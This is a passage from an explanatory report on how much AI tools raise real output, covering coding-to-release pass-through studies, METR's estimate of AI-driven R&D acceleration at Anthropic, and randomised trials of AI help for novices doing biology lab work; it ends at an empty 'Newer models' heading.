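There is less evidence that practice alone closes the gap. The share of workers using Copilot peaked at 55% when they first got access and later settled at around 37%. The saving on email appeared in the first month and persisted, so workers apparently learned quickly how to get it. In the trial with GPT-5.4, doctors who sent more messages did not write better plans, although they may have sent more messages about the hardest cases.

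How people divide work with AI may matter more than how much they use it. In the 2026 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains where people and AI handled different parts of a task. That would be a reason to train people in what to hand over to AI, but the studies also differed in other ways that may explain the larger gains.

Agents, which can carry out a series of steps with little guidance, should narrow the gap when the information they need is already on a computer. A coding agent can read the files itself, so the programmer has less to explain. But an agent helping a patient still has to ask about symptoms, and a novice in a biology laboratory still has to carry out the agent's advice by hand.

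Bean and colleagues ran a test that gives some idea of how much might be gained from better communication. They replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient and consulted the same medical assistants. This simulated patient named a relevant condition 61% of the time, compared with under 34.5% for people and 95% for the assistants when given the full scenario directly. Replacing people therefore closed somewhat less than half of the gap. The rest remained even though the simulated patient could write fluently and had the whole scenario, so users' mistakes can't be the only cause.

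If an agent does the whole task and its user accepts the result, the user scores the same as the model. In the tax example, accountants using such an agent would get 90% of the questions right instead of 75%, and their uplift would double from 15 points to 30. An experiment with a chatbot would underestimate what they gain from the agent. But if only 40% of the firm's accountants used the agent, offering it would raise the average score across all of them by only 12 points.

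## Faster tasks and finished output

People who use AI well may still finish little more work, because it speeds up only part of their job. Suppose a newspaper's reporters draft 50% more articles with AI, but the paper publishes only 10% more because its editors and lawyers check articles no faster. The *pass-through*, the share of a gain on one task that appears in the finished output, is then 10/50, or 20%.

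The task-level result can still be correct when pass-through is low. The publisher needs both figures to see that hiring an editor would probably help more than hiring another reporter. Pass-through may also help explain why coding tools show larger gains in laboratories than in enterprises, because a laboratory task usually ends when the code works.

### One fast stage among several

Suppose coding takes up 30% of the work of producing software, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast. If *s* is coding's original share of the time and *k* is how many times as fast it becomes, the speed of the whole job rises by a factor of

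1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*) = 1 / (0.7 + 0.3/2.8) ≈ 1.24

A 180% gain in coding therefore becomes a 24% gain in software, a pass-through of about 13%. Even if coding took no time, the other work would still take 70% of the original time, so the whole job would be only 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as fast.

The formula assumes that developers spread the time they save across all the stages in the right proportions. If they spend it writing code that nobody has time to review, output rises by less than 24%.

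### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed this process through its stages, using records of more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work under a developer's supervision, and autonomous agents that take an assignment and return finished changes. They used data from Microsoft and traces in public code to identify when each developer first used a tool.

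They then ran a matched event study, pairing each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active over the previous 12 weeks and comparing how the two developers' output changed over the next 30 weeks. They took the comparison developers' records from exactly one year earlier, because many apparent non-users in 2025 may have been using AI privately.

Commits rose by about 40% when developers used autocomplete, 140% when they also used supervised agents, and 180% when they used autonomous agents as well. The 180% corresponds to the factor of 2.8 above, although commits measure output rather than coding speed. The number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50%, and releases (numbered versions packaged for use) by 30%. The percentage increase in releases was therefore about 17% of the increase in commits.

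These totals add the effect on developers who adopted autocomplete in 2022 to the effects on different developers who adopted agents in 2025. The 30% for releases includes no effect from autonomous agents, which can't release software themselves. It also covers only developers who had released something in the 11 weeks before adoption, a minority of the sample.

The estimates for individual products vary widely. Releases rose by 29% among people who adopted Claude Code, but by about 1% with GitHub's supervised agent and hardly at all with OpenAI's Codex. The last two estimates are imprecise, and Claude Code's early users may have been unusually skilled. Still, a firm could not assume that whichever agent it bought would raise releases by 20% or 30%.

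The percentages also average each developer's gain, so they don't measure the increase in total code. A hobbyist who goes from one commit a week to two counts as a 100% gain, the same as a professional who goes from 50 to 100. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active quarter. An employer of full-time programmers should probably expect a gain closer to 62%.

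### What matching can't rule out

Matching makes the two groups similar in the ways the researchers measured, but it can't ensure that they had the same plans. A developer may install an agent because they are about to start a big project, and would have written more code anyway. Developers may also have moved work from private projects to public ones, where the researchers could count it.

To see how much this might matter, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Developers who adopted it made 23% more commits in the long run. Some of that increase may be a real benefit of Docker, so they treat 23% as an upper limit on the bias. A bias that large would leave most of the 109% effect they found for supervised agents, but could account for nearly two-thirds of the 36% effect for autocomplete.

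Because the comparison developers come from a year earlier, the estimated effect could also reflect anything else that changed between the two years, such as better chatbots or a general rise in activity on GitHub. The two groups followed similar trends before adoption, which supports the comparison but doesn't rule out other changes afterwards.

Demirer and colleagues also point out that their autocomplete result agrees with the randomised trials of Copilot that Cui and colleagues analysed, but the agreement is loose. Pull requests rose by 26% and commits by 14% in the trials, compared with 11% and 36% in the matched study. Both show a benefit, and the trial estimates are imprecise enough to allow for the difference, but the trials do not confirm that gains shrink between commits and pull requests.

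A count of releases can also understate how much finished work has increased. If a team keeps publishing one version a month but AI doubles the number of improvements in each version, the count will stay the same.

### Why more code adds so little

Demirer and colleagues model software production as a chain. Lines of code make up files, which developers combine into commits, pull requests, projects and finally releases. At each step, the output of the previous stage has to be combined with fresh effort, such as reviewing the code or deciding how the parts fit together. They calculate how much of a gain survives one step with a constant-elasticity formula:

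*G* = [*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

*A* is the factor by which the previous stage's output rises, and *G* is the resulting factor at the next stage. The weight *θ* measures how much the next stage depends on that output. If *θ* is 0.75, a 1% increase in code initially raises the next stage's output by about 0.75%. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily extra code can replace human effort. At zero, more of one is useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes. Above 1, plenty of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other. The exponent *ρ* converts *σ* into the form the formula needs.

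Demirer and colleagues estimate *σ* at 0.25, which makes *ρ* equal to −3. With equal weights and 2.8 times the coding input, the result is

*G* = [0.5 × 2.8⁻³ + 0.5]^(−1/3) ≈ 1.24

This matches the earlier figure of 1.24 by coincidence. In the first calculation, developers could spend the time they saved on other stages, while here human effort at the next stage is fixed. With unlimited code, the first calculation gives a factor of 1.43 and this one only 1.26.

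The paper's fitted weight is 0.75 rather than 0.5, which raises the factor for a single step to 1.52. But there are five steps between lines of code and a release, so the table applies the formula five times with the fitted values, starting from the measured rise in lines of code.

| | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, formula | Supervised agents, measured | Supervised agents, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
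| Lines of code | 228% | starting point | 741% | starting point |
| Files | 51% | 54% | 187% | 58% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 109% | 32% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 65% | 20% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% | 26% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 20% | 9% |

The formula fits the autocomplete numbers fairly well because Demirer and colleagues chose the two values to fit them. It is more informative about agents. More than tripling the extra code, from 228% to 741%, hardly changes the predicted rise in releases, and even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9.5%. If the formula is right, the measured rise of 20% must come partly from agents helping at later stages, such as by summarising changes for a reviewer.

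The exact elasticity is less certain than the general pattern. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised and assume the same two values at every step. The low value of *σ* also depends heavily on the large drop between lines of code and files. If some of the extra lines were padding, that drop would exaggerate how short developers were of time for other work. Demirer and colleagues doubt that padding matters much for autocomplete, since developers accept each suggestion themselves, but developers can still accept wordy ones.

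### More apps, but no more use

The number of new apps has risen since agents became common, according to the same paper. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. The number of new apps on Google's Play Store partly recovered after a long decline. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, had no increase.

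Total use did not rise with the number of apps. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months, and found no increase in the Apple, Google or Chrome stores. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%.

They conclude that the additional apps have not noticeably benefited consumers, either as hits or as niche products that suit a few people very well. The evidence is strong on hits but weaker on niche products. Most people never rate an app, so one with nine ratings may have hundreds of satisfied users. An app someone builds for a family or club may also be valuable without attracting anyone else.

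Total app use could stay flat even if quality improved, because people have limited time for apps and discover new ones slowly. Demirer and colleagues can't separate this explanation from low quality. Their data also leave out software that companies write for their own use.

### Longer reviews at 718 firms

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied that kind of work, along with other commercial software. They used records from January 2021 to March 2026 from 718 firms that use Jellyfish, a service for tracking engineering teams. The records cover code, calendars and Jira, a system in which teams list jobs and mark them as resolved. They compared firms that adopted AI earlier with firms that adopted it later or not at all. This comparison is sound if the firms would have followed similar trends without AI. That is plausible where security checks and legal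 approval determined when firms adopted it, but less so if fast-growing firms adopted it sooner.

After firms adopted coding agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. These gains are smaller than those on GitHub, partly because they average over everyone at a firm, including people who never used the agents. Earlier assistants, which suggested code or answered questions, had smaller effects, and only the 9% rise in commits was statistically significant.

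The number of Jira jobs resolved did not rise significantly. A resolved job normally means that the code is in use. Chen and Stratton can rule out a gain of more than 12% from agents. They also checked whether jobs had become bigger, which would have hidden an increase in output, and found no sign of it. Pass-through from pull requests could be anywhere from zero to about half, since 12 is roughly half of 23.

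Code review appears to be the bottleneck. When developers used AI agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. METR's *Notes* describe a related result from March 2026, in which project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed automated tests. Developers can now produce such changes quickly, but a colleague still has to determine which ones to reject.

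Longer reviews can remove much of the benefit of faster coding. Suppose coding is again 30% of the work and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while review is 20%. If reviews take 50% longer because the code needs more checking, the whole job becomes 1/(0.5 + 0.3/2.8 + 0.3), or 1.10, times as fast instead of 1.24. If reviews take twice as long, the whole job becomes slightly slower than without AI.

### Pay and hours in Denmark

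Even when AI increases finished output, the gain may not change workers' earnings or hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations in late 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to official records. They found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

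Chatbot users reported saving only about 3% of their working time, so there was little gain to show up in pay or hours. Pay and hours are also poor measures of output, because an employee who saves an hour a week may use it for other work without changing her contracted hours, and her employer may keep the proceeds. The Danish results are therefore consistent with AI doing almost nothing at work, or with it helping modestly while wages did not respond. They predate the spread of coding agents.

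In more recent data, Chen and Stratton similarly found no clear effect of agents on employment. They could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total staff, but their estimate for engineers is much less precise and allows for a fall of up to 13.8%.

### Twice the pace at Anthropic

The strongest evidence that AI can greatly speed up a whole process comes from an AI company. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

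The main public evidence that AI progress has accelerated is an index that combines models' scores on many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The acceleration is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain.

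METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. But the comparison was between one company and its own past, with no control arm, so the 80% is an expert judgement rather than an experimental estimate of uplift.

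Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. According to Bot Mutiny, this included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. The public therefore has to rely largely on trust for a finding that bears directly on pass-through, which is that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

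Overall progress can double even when pass-through is low. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that researchers may need to work about ten times as fast to double the overall pace. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better algorithms, so algorithmic research has to speed up by a factor of perhaps 2 to 3. Testing ideas also takes computing power. If that matters as much as labour, labour has to speed up by the square of this factor, or 4 to 9. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones.

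On those figures, a 900% gain in the speed of research labour produces a 100% gain in progress, a pass-through of 11%. That is lower than the 17% from commits to releases, but the final effect is far larger because the initial gain is so large. Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain. Anthropic staff informally report a similar speedup of about 12 times, but METR's programming trial showed that such reports can be very wrong.

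Her calculation also assumes that labour can replace computing power more easily than code can replace human effort in Demirer and colleagues' model. With their elasticity of 0.25 and equal weights, even infinitely fast researchers would raise output by only 26%. If METR is right that AI has nearly doubled the pace, either bottlenecks limit Anthropic's research less than they limit ordinary software development, or AI is speeding up most stages of that research.

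Higher test scores also don't translate directly into useful work. METR's result covers well-specified tasks, and how well it applies to messier ones is uncertain. Separately, the research organisation Epoch AI found faster progress on three of four measures of AI ability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers. The fourth, which allowed models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Benchmark scores are the relevant output for judging how fast Anthropic's models are improving, but not for judging how much more customers can do with them.

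The distinction between faster tasks and faster progress already affects safety policy. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a doubling of overall progress that is plausibly due to AI, however fast individual tasks have become. Cotra thinks the company has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

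### When AI takes over the later stages

Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and finished software to narrow as AI does more of the later work. Autonomous agents already increase the number of pull requests by 72% but the number of commits by only 34%, presumably because they submit pull requests themselves. Their work enters the process at a later stage, so it has fewer human stages to pass through.

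So far, though, the gain in releases has grown even as pass-through has fallen. With autocomplete, commits rose 36% and releases rose 10%, a pass-through of 28%. With supervised agents, commits rose 109% and releases rose 20%, a pass-through of 19%. Pass-through fell because the gain in commits tripled while the gain in releases roughly doubled. A manager who tracked only pass-through might wrongly conclude that the newer tools were worse.

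Help with review could matter a great deal. In the earlier example, coding takes 30% of the time and review 20%. Making coding 2.8 times as fast raises the speed of the whole job to 1.24 times the original. Halving review time as well would raise it to 1.41 times, almost the same as the 1.43 times that would result from making coding instantaneous without any help for reviewers.

But faster review helps only if it is still good enough. If an AI reviewer approves faulty code, the team will appear to finish more work until users find the faults and developers have to fix them. A study that counts releases over a few weeks would miss much of this repair work. To measure pass-through properly, researchers would need to follow the software after its release and subtract the time spent on repairs.

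Other stages may be harder to speed up. A company may have to wait for customers to try a product or for a regulator to approve it, however quickly its staff and their agents work. Bot Mutiny reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training at Anthropic without human involvement, though researchers described "signs of life". If AI takes over those parts too, estimates of pass-through from today's tools will be too low for Anthropic's research, but they may still hold for a business whose slowest step is finding customers.

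## Trials of AI help for novices in biology

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR. That summer, researchers gave o3 and similar models to people with almost no laboratory experience and asked them to do hands-on biology work. Only 5.2% of this group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of people who had the internet alone.

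Only nine of the 153 participants completed the sequence, so the completion rates are weak evidence that AI was useless or slightly harmful. Other results from the same trial suggest a modest benefit.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 adults, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques, and randomly gave 77 of them access to AI as well as the internet. The 76 people in the control group could use search engines, videos and textbooks, but not AI.

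All participants had four hours of training in how to use language models before finding out which arm they were in. They then worked independently for up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with goals but no instructions. The AI arm could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The people who scored the samples didn't know which arm each sample came from.

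The tasks used low-risk materials to imitate the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. Participants also did a warm-up in handling small volumes of liquid and a final task in measuring RNA. The preregistered main outcome was success at all three core tasks.

| | With AI | Internet alone | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
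|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| Handling liquids | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |

None of these differences was statistically significant, though the difference in cell culture was close (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the cell culture gap was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5%, and significant (p = 0.025). This evidence is weaker than the p-value implies, because the analysis excludes people who dropped out and because testing several tasks makes a significant result more likely to occur by chance.

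Four participants with AI and five without it completed the full sequence. If one more person had succeeded with AI and one fewer without it, the success rates would have been 6.5% and 5.3%, in AI's favour. These small counts make the interval for the risk ratio wide. The data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

### Rare success and low power

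Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates.

| | Control arm, planned | Control arm, observed | AI arm, planned | AI arm, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55.3% | 58% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18.4% | 85.5% | 15.6% |
| Virus production | 42% | 11.8% | 63% | 18.2% |
| All three core tasks | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

If success at one task were independent of success at another, the planned success rates for the control arm would multiply to 13%. The planners assumed that people good at cell culture would also tend to be good at virus production, which raised the figure to 18.8%. They were nearly right about the control arm's success at cell culture, but underestimated how much AI would help with it. They overestimated the control arm's success at the other two core tasks more than threefold.

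At the planned success rates, a trial with 75 people in each arm would have had a 90% chance of detecting the benefit. The actual rates made detection much harder. Only five of 76 people succeeded without AI, so about 13 of 77, or 2.6 times the control arm's rate, would have had to succeed with it for the difference to be statistically significant under the trial's test.

A trial of this size would usually miss a smaller but still important benefit. Doubling the odds of success (the number of successes for each failure) would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, or nine or ten people in the AI arm. Hong and colleagues estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a benefit of that size, an odds ratio of 2, and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3.

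The lack of a significant difference in this trial doesn't mean that AI gave no uplift. The interval for the difference in success rates runs from about 10 percentage points lower with AI to 7 points higher. That is good evidence against a large absolute gain, and it is very hard to reconcile with the 20-point gain the planners assumed. But the trial doesn't rule out the relative gain they assumed, because their risk ratio of 2.15 lies inside the interval for the observed ratio.

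### What the forecasters got wrong

The same distinction matters for the forecasts that others made before the results were known. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many participants would complete the core sequence. The group consisted of 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

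| | Internet alone | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters, median | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists, median | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Most forecasters overestimated how well novices would do in both arms and how much AI would help them. The superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates. The virologists, who know the work best, were furthest away, perhaps because people who have practised a technique for years forget how hard it was to learn. But the virologists' forecasts also implied the smallest relative benefit from AI, a ratio of 1.3, which is close to the 1.42 that the researchers later estimated by combining all the tasks. These ratios are rough, since each divides one median by another, but they suggest that the virologists misjudged novices more than they misjudged AI.

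After learning the results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of the AI arm would succeed if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. They also slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak. They may have given the trial's result too much weight. Four of 77 people succeeded, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 13%, and a repeat could find twice as many successes even if the models had not improved.

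### Signs of help along the way

Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model to get more information from the same participants. The model estimates a separate effect for each task but pulls it towards the average across tasks, most strongly where there is little data. It also allows for some people being more capable than others. It estimates that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

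This is probably a better guide to the size of the benefit than the ratio of 0.79 for the full sequence, because it is based on 279 successes instead of nine. However, more than three-quarters of those successes come from the two easiest tasks, cell culture and the warm-up. The researchers also chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it can suggest a modest benefit but can't replace the registered result.

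The upper limit for a whole project could be higher than the 2.62 for one task, because gains can multiply across tasks. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of three unrelated tasks, it would multiply the chance of succeeding at all three by 1.42³, or 2.9. The gains would compound less in this trial because the same people tended to succeed at several tasks. The model's estimate for the core sequence was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

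Participants with AI also got further before they stopped. The researchers divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI arm for 21 of them. (Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* groups the steps differently and reports 16 out of 17.) The 21 results aren't independent, because someone who never starts a task can't complete its later steps, so early differences between the arms persist. A model that accounts for the order of the steps puts the probability that AI helped people progress at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

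In cell culture, the AI arm also succeeded about six days sooner on average, and those who succeeded typically needed three attempts instead of four. A person who gets further in eight weeks may eventually finish, so a longer trial might have found a larger gain in completed work. But that depends on what stopped people, and in molecular cloning the AI arm was ahead at every step except the last.

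### Why high test scores did not carry over

Biology benchmarks mostly consist of questions that experts wrote in technical language. A novice may not know which details matter, how to describe a problem or when an answer is wrong. Hong and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks are therefore a poor guide to how much a novice will benefit from AI. Bean and colleagues found a similar gap between test performance and benefit to users in medical advice.

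Laboratory work also requires tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to put into words, so text may be a poor way to teach it. Participants in both arms most often named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, and those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

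But the results for individual tasks don't fit a simple version of this explanation. AI seems to have helped most with cell culture, which depends heavily on careful handling and on judging cells by eye. In molecular cloning, which starts with a decision that people can make entirely on a computer, the AI arm did slightly worse than the control arm.

Bad advice explains part of this. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez et al. (2026) reanalysed the AI arm's conversations and notebooks for RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. To succeed at cloning, participants first had to choose the right materials and a suitable method. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones and then used those.

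| Stage of the cloning task | People in the AI arm |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

The original count found that 56 people had chosen correctly, and 12 of them (21%) succeeded at the practical work. The new count reduced the 56 to 29, with 12 of them (41%) succeeding. The practical work was therefore less of an obstacle than it had seemed, and the models' mistakes were a greater obstacle.

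As a rough estimate, if good advice had led all 60 people to the right choices and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have completed the task, 1.75 times the control arm's rate. This estimate is generous to AI, because people who chose correctly despite bad advice were probably more capable than the rest. Still, the trial's result for cloning seems to reflect the models of mid-2025 as much as the limits of written help.

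Participants may also have benefited less because they didn't use the models well. As METR points out, a trial like this measures what the model can do and how well people use it at the same time. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but their total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). About 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. The image records don't cover Claude, so the true share may be lower.

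The cell culture results are only weak evidence against this explanation. Heavier users of AI were not clearly more likely to succeed, but the estimate is very imprecise. The odds of success were 1.39 times as high for each standard deviation of extra use (interval 0.71 to 2.73), so a large benefit remains possible. People also chose how much to use AI, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions. The number of images people uploaded also had no clear connection with success.

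Of these explanations, wrong advice has the most direct evidence, at least for cloning. The evidence on elicitation is too weak to show how much better a skilled user would have done. Physical skill clearly matters, since more than half of the people who made the right choices in the cloning task still failed, but it can't explain the whole result.

### A pilot with ten people

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. The result was more encouraging, but the study had only ten participants, all employees with no laboratory experience. Five could use the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. Each person had up to two attempts at a harmless three-day procedure.

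On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. After two attempts, four people with AI and three without it had succeeded. These three additional successes changed the risk ratio from 3 to 1.33. Specialists also helped people who got stuck, which may have narrowed the gap.

With groups this small, even four successes against one would not be statistically significant. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should not aim for formal hypothesis tests, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and the outcomes are too hard to measure. They would instead record in detail where each person succeeds or fails and how that person uses the AI system.

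This approach can reveal problems that a success rate doesn't show. In preliminary sessions with a version of ChatGPT that could use video and audio, the model repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Participants who later used o1 said its long answers slowed them down. In the reanalysis of Active Site's cloning task, the researchers also could find the wrong choices only by reading the notebooks.

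But a detailed record can't show whether three successes against one reflect a useful model or three unusually capable people. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a control arm and enough participants, and Active Site's trial shows that researchers can recruit far more than ten. Detailed records are therefore more useful alongside a randomised comparison than in place of one.

The two teams' experiences also conflict on how hard the task should be. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, because otherwise there is little room to improve. Active Site's task was that hard, and so few participants succeeded that the trial had little statistical power. If nobody in the control arm had succeeded, however, five successes in the AI arm would have been enough for a significant result. A very hard task therefore works well for detecting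 whether a model makes something newly possible, but poorly for measuring a modest improvement in something a few people can already do.

### Written plans and computer-based tasks

Most other studies of biological uplift have scored what people write, and the first ones found little uplift. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND asked 36 people with varied backgrounds to plan a hypothetical attack. Access to a language model made no significant difference to how workable the plans were. Average scores were slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with another, and the models' refusals hindered participants.

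OpenAI ran a similar study of GPT-4 with 50 biology experts and 50 students, and published it in 2024 as *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-aided Biological Threat Creation*. Access to the model raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both studies tested systems that are now long out of date, so their results are mainly of historical interest.

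Later planning trials found larger gains. The uplift in Anthropic's bioweapon-planning trials with Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. However, such trials had only about eight to ten people per group. A plan can also earn most of the available marks while omitting something essential, and Anthropic reported in 2025 that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

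The largest reported gain comes from questions and programming tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. They got about 5% right with the internet alone and just over 17% with AI.

The paper's summary describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and the risk ratio is about 3.4. The interval for the odds ratio (2.63 to 6.87) still leaves little doubt that AI helped on these tasks.

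On several sets of problems, novices with AI also scored higher than experts without it. In one virology test, the novices with AI averaged 0.277, compared with 0.222 for experts and 0.051 for novices without AI. The comparison with experts is uneven, though, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did with AI help. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 0.492 alone, while novices with AI averaged 0.253. Much of the uplift could therefore have come from copying the model's answers, and people would have gained more by copying more often. Copying an answer isn't enough in a laboratory, where someone still has to carry out the advice.

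AI made no clear difference on one long virology problem, where participants scored 0.534 with it and 0.582 without it. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the research paper that contained most of what participants needed, and they suspect this removed the advantage of searching with AI. Refusals by the models and a missing part of the instructions also affect this result. Even so, it shows that an AI system can add little to written work if the control group already has the right document.

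### Does uplift fall as the work becomes physical?

The studies seem to form a pattern, with large gains on written questions and small ones in the laboratory.

| | Participants | AI systems | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 36, with varied experience | Two early models | Written attack plans | No significant difference |
| OpenAI | 50 experts and 50 students | GPT-4 | Written answers | Up 0.88 and 0.25 points out of 10 |
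| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Mostly 2025 models | Answers and code | 17% correct against 5% |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | o1 | Laboratory procedure, two attempts | 4 of 5 succeeded against 3 of 5 |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Mid-2025 models | Laboratory tasks | Typical task 1.42 times as likely to succeed |

The early studies found small gains on written work, which doesn't fit the pattern of larger gains on written tasks than in the laboratory. But they used much weaker models, so their results don't show how much current systems add to a written plan. The most useful comparison is between Zhang and colleagues and Hong and colleagues, who both gave novices models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues' risk ratio of 3.4 on computer-based tasks is above the upper end (2.62) of Hong and colleagues' interval for a typical laboratory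 task.

Better models can't explain that gap, but the studies differed in more than physical work. The computer-based study used hard questions that novices without AI almost always got wrong, so the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it could be high. In cell culture, 55% of the control arm succeeded, so the ratio could not have exceeded 1.8 even if everyone with AI had succeeded. The laboratory trial also gave people eight weeks to learn from videos and their own mistakes, which helped the control arm too.

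The methods differed too. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one arm. In the computer-based study, ten participants did most of the question-and-answer work, alternating between working with and without AI, so the result depends on relatively few people. Some participants in that study had also tested language models before, and may have been better at getting answers from them.

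In Active Site's trial, AI helped little with the part of cloning that people could do on a computer, because its advice was often wrong, and it seems to have helped more with the hands-on work of growing cells. This comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of physical work, and it doesn't fit the idea that physical work reduces the benefit of AI. Physical work probably does reduce the benefit when a model's advice is good, because people can make mistakes in following it, but researchers can't tell from these studies by how much. To find out, they would have to give the same people both a written and a practical version of the same task.

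### Newer models

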